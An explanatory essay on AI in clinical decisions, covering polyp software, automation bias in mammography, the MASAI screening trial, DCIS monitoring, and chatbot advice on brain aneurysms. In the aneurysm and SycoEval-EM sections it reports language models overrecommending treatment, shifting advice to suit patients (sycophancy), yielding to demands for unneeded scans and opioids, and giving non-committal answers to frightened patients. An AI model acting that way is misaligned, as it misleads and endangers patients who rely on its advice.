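Whether the software improves the endoscopist's decision matters more than how well it performs alone. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies in which endoscopists judged 2,503 polyps of up to 5 millimetres in the rectum and sigmoid colon, first without the software's label and then with it.

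The endoscopists would have left 55.4% of the polyps in place on their own judgement and 58.4% with the label. The share of adenomas and other potentially cancerous polyps they would have left by mistake fell from 8.2% to 7.5%. Neither change was statistically significant. The decisions were simulated, and endoscopists might be more cautious if a polyp were really going to stay in the patient.

The software therefore added little. Without it, the endoscopists could still have left more than half of these polyps in place. In *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps*, Hassan, Maselli and colleagues (2024) likewise found neither benefit nor harm from using the label to decide which removed polyps could be discarded without laboratory examination.

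Most endoscopists still take the polyp out. *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*, a study from Singapore, attributes this to their experience and comfort with the strategy and to the software's limits. Removing a tiny polyp is quick, and the pathologist's report then shows what it was. An endoscopist who leaves it has no such report and could be blamed if the patient later develops cancer.

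Endoscopists also have good reason to doubt a reassuring label. *HUMAN-MACHINE INTERACTION IN OPTICAL POLYP DIAGNOSIS* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) covers 754 polyps under 10 millimetres for which endoscopists could accept or reject the software's label. The "hyperplastic" labels they accepted were wrong 31.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for "neoplastic" labels. The first figure is three times the American limit, though that limit applies only to tiny polyps at the end of the bowel. When endoscopists rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label, they reclassified the polyp as a sessile serrated lesion in 29.5% of cases. Dubois and colleagues consider this bias towards the more serious diagnosis safe, but warn that it could lead to more colonoscopies.

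Sessile serrated lesions are a particular problem because most of the software has no category for them. GI Genius can only label them "adenoma" or "non-adenoma", and Lagström and colleagues counted "non-adenoma" as correct unless the cells already looked abnormal. NICE's experts objected to treating these lesions as insignificant, since they can become cancer. GI Genius also doesn't take into account where in the bowel a polyp is, although serrated lesions are more dangerous higher up. When its confidence is too low, the software gives no prediction, as happened with 33 of the 221 tiny polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon in Denmark, and the endoscopist would normally remove those too.

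NICE has therefore restricted characterisation software to research, while allowing hospitals to use detection software. This is reasonable given the accuracy figures, but English patients will get the software that leads to more removals without the software meant to prevent some of them. For now, a harmless polyp will be left in place only if the endoscopist is confident enough to leave it.

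## Mammograms: what radiologists do with a wrong AI flag

A radiologist needs confidence to dismiss a mark that software has made on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, just as an endoscopist needs it to leave a polyp that software has labelled an adenoma. A flag on a mammogram doesn't itself remove any tissue, but it starts a series of tests that can end in an operation. Several research teams have studied what radiologists do when the software is wrong about a mammogram.

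### From the mammogram to the operation

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes what happens next in Sweden. If either radiologist flags an abnormality, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman or send her a letter saying she is healthy. A recalled woman has more X-rays or an ultrasound scan. If the abnormality still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a needle biopsy.

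Many radiologists sum up a mammogram with a BI-RADS category. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks worrying. Category 3 means "probably harmless" and usually leads to another scan after six months, while 4 and 5 are suspicious enough for a biopsy. A mistake of one category can therefore make no difference to the woman or lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

If the biopsy shows invasive cancer, a surgeon normally removes it. Sometimes the biopsy instead shows ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not broken through its wall. Some DCIS would never become invasive, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so they usually operate on DCIS too.

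A false AI flag leads to a needless operation only if it goes uncorrected through the discussion, the extra imaging and the biopsy. If a cancer is missed, nobody checks again until the next screening round, unless the woman notices a lump first.

### Twelve wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the "AI". Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

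| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

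The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Every rating came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice. A radiologist who chose category 2 instead of 1 also counted as wrong, even though the woman would have gone home either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product.

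Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. On their scale, the average bias was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Less experienced radiologists were therefore more easily swayed towards suspecting cancer. But these figures only compare levels of experience, so they don't show whether radiologists are more likely to follow an error towards cancer than one towards health. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that radiologists in earlier experiments followed mistakes in both directions.

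### Which way the errors pull

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how both kinds of AI mistake affect readers, using a real product. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with the software's marks on them. The researchers had deliberately included many of the software's mistakes: 14 cancers it had not marked and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked.

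On the 14 cancers the software left unmarked, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. On the 14 wrongly marked images, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks do not seem to have caused more false alarms.

One reason may be that marks with low scores reassured the readers. The software scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed any that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged this mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did with the software.

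The software may not have caused these changes. All the readers used it in the second round, so the study can't rule out that they became less suspicious over the six weeks for some other reason. They would then have flagged fewer women, which would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. Eye-tracking gives some support for the software being responsible. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. However, the difference was small, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47.

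Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a larger set of images. Their radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. With AI, the individual readers changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 the reader dismissed a cancer.

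After the consensus discussions, the radiologists recalled 94 fewer women with the software than without it. Of these, 71 were healthy and 23 had cancer. By the threshold formula, that exchange is worthwhile only for someone who would decline further tests at a 24% risk of cancer. That threshold is far too high when the next step is usually just another scan. The figure does not apply to ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and there are many more healthy women who could be spared a recall for each cancer radiologists might miss.

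The artificial mix of patients also helps to explain the direction of the AI's effect. Without AI, these radiologists cleared only 67% of the healthy women, whereas the original screening radiologists had cleared 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the study gradually sensed how much cancer was in the set and became more suspicious. The software's threshold had been set for normal screening, and on its own it cleared 96% of the healthy women. Using it moved the radiologists' decisions back towards the software's balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

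If that account is right, software that flags freely should have the opposite effect on doctors, and there is some evidence that it does. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read after a human colleague with radiologists who read after an AI system. The AI cleared only 71.5% of healthy women, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Estimated recalls in ordinary screening were 208 per 1,000 women when the AI read first and 168 when a human did. Sensitivity was 85.2% after the AI and 90.7% after a colleague, so the 40 extra recalls brought no gain in cancers found.

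Wrong flags again affect inexperienced doctors the most. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment with nine readers of brain scans, in which the software falsely marked some normal blood vessels as bulging. The inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. The very experienced readers' assessments did not change. These figures cover only false flags, so we cannot use them to compare the effects of false and missing flags.

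A wrong AI output can lead radiologists to recall more women or fewer, depending on how the software's threshold compares with their own and whether the screen shows only a flag or a score. This evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that AI makes radiologists recall more women.

### Doctors using language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* says the fluent prose of a language model's advice plausibly makes automation bias worse, although none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study in which doctors received suggestions while questioning the patient, reports a sign of over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong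 advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments with those of doctors who had not, and a classification program could hardly distinguish them. Test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly either, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether a language model makes doctors do more or less. But the trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so it does not show what the doctors would have done with bad advice. The averages could also be similar even if a few patients had a needless test and a few others missed a necessary one.

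### Overruling a flag

Experiments like these measure how an AI flag affects a radiologist's judgement. A radiologist who has already decided that a flag is wrong still has to overrule it, which is a separate difficulty.

A radiologist who reads an unmarked mammogram as normal has nothing to explain. To dismiss a flag, the radiologist has to decide against a visible mark, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. If the woman later develops cancer at that spot, those images show that the software had marked it. A needless recall leaves no such evidence of a mistake, and it usually ends with the woman learning that she doesn't have cancer.

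*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to look for bleeding in the brain. It found that 32% worried about their legal position when they overrode the software, and only 6% said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. If breast radiologists are similar, the 6% is probably too low, given how much sensitivity the readers in Taib and colleagues' study lost. A radiologist has to reject a flag knowingly but can follow the absence of one without noticing.

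The legal worry has a basis. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors read about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

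| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, with a figure for how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Jurors therefore judged a radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for making the same mistake alone. They assigned less blame when they were told the software's error rates. The fall to a third applies to cases where the AI had also missed the bleed, but Bernstein also concluded that people are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it can be wrong.

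The order of work also affects how people judge the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if he or she had read the scan only once, after the flag. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) cautions that such experiments cannot predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed something.

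In all these invented cases, the patient was suing because the radiologist did too little, not because of a needless biopsy. A radiologist who thinks mainly about lawsuits would therefore recall every woman the software flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result.

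Legal blame need not favour intervention, though. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave American adults, German adults and German doctors a case about the dose of a cancer drug. When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups judged a doctor who rejected it less reasonable than one who accepted it. Americans gave the doctor who rejected it an average rating of 4.74 out of 7, and the one who accepted it 5.45. When the AI recommended something non-standard, people rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. So an AI's advice to wait would probably put legal pressure on a doctor to wait only where waiting is already standard care.

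### Screening 106,000 women

Laboratory experiments contain far more AI mistakes than a radiologist would see in a normal week. The best evidence from practice is MASAI, a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

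In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low score and two read those with a high score, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers of cases.

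| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| All cancers | 420 (7.9 per 1,000) | 355 (6.7 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, and false alarms rose by at most about one per 1,000 women. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

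Interval cancers are the best test of whether missing flags falsely reassure radiologists, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss will often be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. The data don't establish ecancer's claim that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. Still, if missing flags had harmed screening as much as the laboratory results might suggest, interval cancers should have become more common, especially since only one radiologist read the images of many women in the AI group.

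The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Taib and colleagues chose their images so that the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of the AI's mistakes and its correct marks, and the benefit was evidently at least as large as the harm. The Swedish radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, so a programme that relies on novices might do worse.

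### How many of the extra cancers mattered

The Swedish result is a clear success by net benefit at any plausible threshold, because the software added many true positives and few false ones. But net benefit also counts overdiagnosed cancers as true positives. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

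In the trial, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over two years. That left 65 more women in the AI group with a cancer diagnosis, which is a rough upper limit on the diagnoses that AI added. If the software had only brought forward diagnoses that would otherwise have come within two years, the AI group would have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, and both groups would have had the same total.

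Some of these 65 women may have had cancers that the next mammogram would have found, when treatment might have been harder, and others may have been overdiagnosed. The difference of 65 is also subject to chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 120. If all 65 women were overdiagnosed, overdiagnosis would account for 19% of the cancers found at screening with AI. The true share is probably well below that, but two years of follow-up can't show how far below.

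*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel considers this a sign of real benefit, but slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble share these features with early, curable ones.

The increase in sensitivity doesn't settle the question either. Adding 65 harmless cancers found at screening to the group without AI would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9% without helping anyone. That 4.1-point rise is more than half of the improvement the trial reports.

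Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer (DCIS). The software may still have found more DCIS. Because DCIS rarely causes symptoms, nearly all known cases come from screening, so measured sensitivity will be high however many cases radiologists overlook. The results for interval cancers are more encouraging. Invasive cases fell from 89 to 75 and aggressive types from 59 to 43, though the researchers report these figures only descriptively.

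Later screening rounds will help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI only found cancers sooner, the women screened without it should have more cancers at their next mammogram. If the AI group's total is still higher after several rounds, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning on a larger scale. They compare a screened population with an unscreened one and count the extra DCIS cases as overdiagnosed.

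### What a flag should lead to

The harm overdiagnosis does to women depends on what doctors do after the biopsy. An American trial called COMET tested whether women with low-risk DCIS need surgery straight away. Shelley Hwang and colleagues recruited women aged 40 or over who had hormone-sensitive DCIS of low or intermediate grade and no sign of invasive cancer. They published the two-year results in December 2024.

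Researchers randomly assigned 484 women to usual care, which meant surgery with or without radiotherapy, and 473 to active monitoring, which meant regular mammograms and an operation if invasive cancer appeared. Women in both groups could take hormone-blocking drugs, and most did. After two years, doctors had found invasive cancer in the same breast in 5.9% of the usual-care group and 4.2% of the monitored group.

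Monitoring does not prevent cancer, so the lower figure of 4.2% could be an underestimate. A biopsy needle samples only part of the abnormal area, and when a surgeon removes all of it, the pathologist sometimes finds an invasive cancer that was already there. Some of the monitored women probably had such cancers too, and two years of mammograms may not have revealed them.

Many women did not follow their assigned treatment. Only 264 of the 484 in the usual-care group had surgery (55%), while 82 of the 473 in the monitored group did (17%). This made the groups more alike, which is a serious weakness in a trial meant to show that monitoring is no worse than surgery, because groups treated similarly tend to have similar results whether or not monitoring is safe.

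Two years is also a short time for a disease that can take a decade or more to become invasive. The trial includes longer follow-up, and those results will matter more than the first ones. For now, COMET makes monitoring a reasonable choice for a well-informed woman with low-risk DCIS who will keep her appointments and would accept surgery if the disease progressed, but it does not show that surgery is unnecessary.

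It also doesn't justify ignoring flags. Every woman in COMET had already had a biopsy, and her doctors could not have known from the mammogram alone that her DCIS was low-risk. DCIS usually appears on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium, and radiologists seem reluctant to dismiss these even when the software does not flag them. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the first reader withdrew 8% of positive assessments where calcium was visible, compared with 29% where the sign was distorted tissue. More sensitive software may well increase the number of women diagnosed with DCIS, and if surgery follows automatically, some of them will have an operation they did not need. A flag is a good reason for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, but the decision about surgery should be based on the biopsy result rather than the flag.

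### Showing doubt, reading first and moving the threshold

In RSNA's report of the experiment, Dratsch suggested that software should display its confidence level. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that researchers from Massachusetts General Hospital and elsewhere have now tried a version of this. Their system sorts each mammogram into one of three zones. In two zones the AI's positive or negative result is reliable, and in the third the radiologist should rely on their own judgement.

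Mean sensitivity was 61.7% for unaided reading, 73.3% with standard AI and 93% or 95% with the three zones (Hall gives both figures). Neither specificity nor overall AUC differed significantly, so some of the gain in sensitivity may come from radiologists being more willing to call a mammogram suspicious. The researchers want larger studies.

Showing the software's reasons is a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns that a coloured map of suspicious areas shows where the software reacted but not why. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he advises trainees to form their own opinion before they look at the AI's output.

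Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's marks makes sense, particularly for cancers the software misses, because the radiologist searches the whole image before the absence of a mark can cut the search short. But the evidence for this advice is limited, since the mock-juror experiment shows that reading first reduces blame, not that it reduces errors. Reading twice also takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI in screening. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues are testing whether to show the AI's marks at once or only when the radiologist asks for them.

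Another option is to change the threshold at which marks appear. Taib and colleagues recommend settings that leave fewer cancers unmarked, since their readers could dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid increasing the number of marks, because reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. These aims conflict if the software stays the same, because a lower threshold marks more healthy tissue as well as more cancers. The 40 additional recalls per 1,000 women after an AI that flagged freely suggest that readers may not always dismiss the extra marks. None of these studies compared two thresholds with the same radiologists, so the best setting is unknown.

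In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser points out that updating the software or the X-ray machine can change the AI's performance without even experienced radiologists noticing. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images from its own population.

The Swedish trial instead used a threshold to select high-scoring mammograms for a second radiologist to read. People still decided which women to recall. Lowering this threshold mainly takes up more of radiologists' time, whereas lowering a threshold for recall would send more healthy women for scans and biopsies.

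## Brain aneurysms: chatbots asked whether to treat or observe

A patient who asks a language model about a brain aneurysm can get advice for or against an operation in the first reply, often before seeing a specialist, whereas a flag on a mammogram leads to more tests before anyone decides on surgery.

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery that supplies the brain. About 3% of people have one, according to *Factors Influencing the Management of Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysms*, and many find out from a scan done for an unrelated reason. If the aneurysm bursts, blood spreads around the brain. About 30–40% of patients who have this kind of bleed die, and about 19% of the survivors need help with everyday activities.

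Doctors have two main ways to prevent an aneurysm from rupturing. In clipping, a surgeon opens the skull and closes the neck of the aneurysm with a small metal clip. In coiling, a doctor threads a catheter up to the aneurysm and packs it with fine wire. Both procedures can cause a stroke or a bleed. The alternative is active surveillance with repeat scans, which specialists call observation.

### A risk now or a risk later

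*Management of unruptured intracranial aneurysms* (López‐Grueiro Valcarce, Pulido Fraiz and colleagues) cites European guidelines that put the risk of rupture at 0.8% a year. Treatment causes a disabling complication in 4% of patients and fails in 10–18%.

If a patient would otherwise live another 20 years, the chance of no rupture in that time is 0.992 to the power of 20, or about 85%, which leaves a 15% chance of a rupture. If 35% of ruptures are fatal and 19% of survivors become dependent, about 47% of ruptures end in death or dependence. Without treatment, the patient's risk of death or dependence from a rupture is therefore about 7%.

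Treatment carries an immediate 4% risk of disability. If it fails in 14% of patients, and failure leaves their original risk unchanged, the total risk over 20 years is about 4.9%, so by this count treatment is better than observation.

But a patient who has a treatment complication next month loses nearly all of the 20 years, while one whose aneurysm ruptures loses about half of them, because a rupture comes on average about halfway through. The table therefore also counts healthy months lost, on the harsh assumption that disability and dependence are as bad as death.

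| Years left to live | Rupture if untreated | Death or dependence if untreated | Death, dependence or disability if treated | Healthy months lost if untreated | Healthy months lost if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 9 | 11 |
| 30 | 21.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 19 | 17 |

Treatment adds healthy time overall only for someone with more than about 26 years left to live. This threshold depends heavily on the rupture rate, for which Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, give a range of 0.5% to 1% a year. The threshold is 42 years at the lower rate and 21 at the higher one.

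They also cite complications in about 5% of patients after coiling and similar procedures, and poor neurological outcomes in 13.9% after clipping. At a rate of 13.9%, clipping an average aneurysm isn't justified, however long the patient would live. But surgeons mostly operate on aneurysms with a higher risk of rupture, so the average is only a starting point.

The rupture rates are disputed. *Factors Influencing the Management of Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysms* describes a large study that found very low rates for aneurysms under 7 millimetres. The study did not randomise patients, so those who went untreated may have been at unusually low risk. For a typical patient of about 60, the choice between treatment and observation is close, and reasonable doctors can disagree.

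### Sixty-seven patients in Melbourne

Narayan and colleagues tested how language models choose between treating and observing brain aneurysms, using the records of 67 adults whom doctors had referred to Monash Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, in 2025. Its multidisciplinary team had recommended observation for 49 of them and treatment for 18 (coiling for 10 and clipping for 8). The researchers turned each record into a short clinical summary without identifying details and gave it to ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through the public websites, with web browsing switched off. Each model answered five times for each patient, and the researchers used the majority answer.

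Two papers came out of this work. The one already named compares the models with each other and with the team. The other, by Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, also varies who seems to be asking. These are the results for the clinician-style summary, and the last two rows follow from the published totals:

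| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the model recommended treatment | 32 | 29 | 23 |
| Same choice as the team | 49 (73.1%) | 50 (74.6%) | 48 (71.6%) |
| Model would treat, team observed | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Model would observe, team treated | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A rule that always recommended observation would have matched the team for 49 of the 67 patients, as often as Gemini did and more often than Claude, so agreement of more than 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this problem, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.46 for ChatGPT and 0.34 for Claude.

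When Gemini and ChatGPT disagreed with the team, they nearly always recommended treating a patient the team had chosen to observe, and chance does not easily explain this pattern. Claude did not lean significantly in either direction, but it was not necessarily the safest of the three, because it would not have treated seven of the 18 patients the team wanted to treat.

All three models agreed on 54 of the 67 patients, so a patient could get different advice depending on which chatbot they used. Claude alone gave a different answer in eight of the other 13 cases, and in seven of those eight it recommended observation while the other two recommended treatment. Individual models were more consistent with themselves, giving the same answer all five times for just over 80% of patients.

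Narayan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The published literature on aneurysms is mostly about operations, so a model trained on it may learn to favour them. Developers also train models to satisfy users, who may prefer a definite plan to more waiting. They suggest Claude was more restrained because of the written principles that its developer, Anthropic, uses in training. They tested none of these explanations. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the tendencies of these versions show what can go wrong but are not a guide to the advice a patient would get today.

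### When the patient does the asking

Patients do not write like clinicians, so for the other paper Narayan and colleagues rewrote each summary three times in the patient's voice, without changing the medical facts. One version was neutral, one ended with the patient's fear of being treated, and one ended with the fear of leaving the aneurysm alone. With the original summary, this made four prompts per patient and 4,020 answers in all.

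The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model would have treated, with the number of non-committal answers in brackets. The team would have treated 18.

| Prompt | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's summary | 32 (0) | 29 (0) | 23 (0) |
| Patient, neutral | 21 (4) | 29 (0) | 24 (4) |
| Patient, afraid of treatment | 24 (1) | 29 (1) | 15 (13) |
| Patient, afraid of leaving it alone | 20 (6) | 32 (0) | 19 (7) |

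In five of these twelve combinations, the chatbot recommended treatment significantly more often than the team did. These were all four of ChatGPT's combinations and Gemini's with the clinician's summary. The other seven did not differ significantly from the team.

Changing the speaker from clinician to patient affected Gemini's recommendations more than adding fear did. When a neutral patient's version replaced the clinician's summary of the same aneurysms, Gemini dropped its recommendation to treat seven patients and added none, and its lean was no longer significant. Gemini and ChatGPT also moved from clipping towards coiling when the patient was speaking. Among patients they would have treated either way, Gemini switched six from clipping to coiling and ChatGPT switched seven, and neither switched anyone back.

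Claude reacted most to the fear of treatment. In ten cases, it switched from recommending treatment to an answer that committed to neither option. Narayan and colleagues criticise this for leaving patients without guidance when they most need it. This criticism seems too harsh for a decision this close, especially since their other paper acknowledges that team discussions often leave more than one option open. A non-committal answer could be useful if it explained what the choice depended on, but not if it only sent the patient back to the doctor.

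The researchers describe these shifts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to want. The evidence for that is mixed. A sycophantic model should recommend less treatment to patients who fear treatment and more to those who fear a rupture. ChatGPT's answers fit the second half of this prediction, but by only three patients. Gemini's answers moved in the opposite direction in both cases. It recommended treatment 24 times for patients who feared treatment, 20 times for those who feared a rupture and 21 times in the neutral version.

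Narayan and colleagues also checked whether each change of advice brought a model closer to the team's exact choice. After the patient voiced a fear, 10 of the 28 changes did. They conclude that anxiety moved the models' advice away from expert opinion, but this result could easily be due to chance. Between 78% and 97% of the definite recommendations stayed the same from one prompt to the next.

The patient's fear changed the wording of the replies more than the advice. When the patient feared a rupture, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with an expression of empathy, compared with 40% when the patient feared treatment. Gemini's replies to patients who feared a rupture also had more words expressing confidence, and fewer expressing doubt, than any other group in the study. ChatGPT's replies were about 100 words long and almost never showed empathy, while Claude's were more than twice as long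 and nearly always carried a disclaimer. All three models cited guidelines or research more often when the patient feared a rupture. A warm, confident reply that cites a guideline would probably persuade many frightened patients, but such replies were no more likely to match the team's view.

Phrasing also affected accuracy in *Sense and Sensitivity*, the comparison of models with physicians on who needs a visit or a test. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the cases in more emotional or colloquial language. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. In that analysis, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewriting, and another model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 13.

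*SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency consultations in which patients demanded care they did not need. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan and 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The researchers suspect that models give more weight to immediate, obvious harms than to delayed ones. One delayed harm of an unnecessary scan is finding an aneurysm that would never have burst.

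### Ten patients all three models would treat

Given the clinician's summary, all three models recommended treatment for ten patients whose team had chosen observation. Narayan and colleagues went back to the hospital records to find out why.

| Patient | In favour of treatment | Likely reasons for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 61 | Earlier bleed; aneurysm had needed retreatment twice | Both aneurysms small and stable on the latest scan |
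| Woman, 55 | Earlier bleed; several aneurysms; smoker | Most already treated; the untreated one unchanged |
| Woman, 71 | Growth from 2.2 to about 4 mm in two years | Still small; part of her brain had shrunk |
| Woman, 58 | Aneurysm of 8 mm; smoker | It lay outside the brain's outer lining, where the risk is lower; missed appointments |
| Man, 52 | Aneurysm had come back after treatment | Latest scan showed it almost closed |
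| Woman, 57 | Bleed from another aneurysm; family history | Remaining two only 3 mm; non-smoker with normal blood pressure |
| Woman, 52 | Earlier bleed; aneurysm growing slowly; smoker | Progressive dementia |
| Man, 66 | Three aneurysms, one irregular; family history | All 3 mm or less and stable for four years; kept cancelling scans |
| Man, 53 | Earlier bleed; large remnant after treatment | Stroke during the last treatment; severe artery and heart disease |
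| Woman, 70 | Some growth, at a branching point | Very little growth in six years; her age |

According to Narayan and colleagues, the prompt left out something important that the team knew in every one of these cases. The clearest omissions are the dementia, the 71-year-old's shrunken brain tissue and the 53-year-old's heart and artery disease. In other cases, the prompt omitted the team's earlier decisions and the treatment history, so it presented patients under long-term surveillance as if their aneurysms were new.

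This makes the models' advice considerably more excusable. A doctor who did not know that the 53-year-old had had a stroke during treatment might well have recommended another attempt. But the excuse is weaker for some of the ten patients. The models were given the information that the 70-year-old's aneurysm had grown very slowly, and the researchers' standard list of facts for each patient included age and aneurysm size. A model that advised treating her had most of the information it needed to advise against it.

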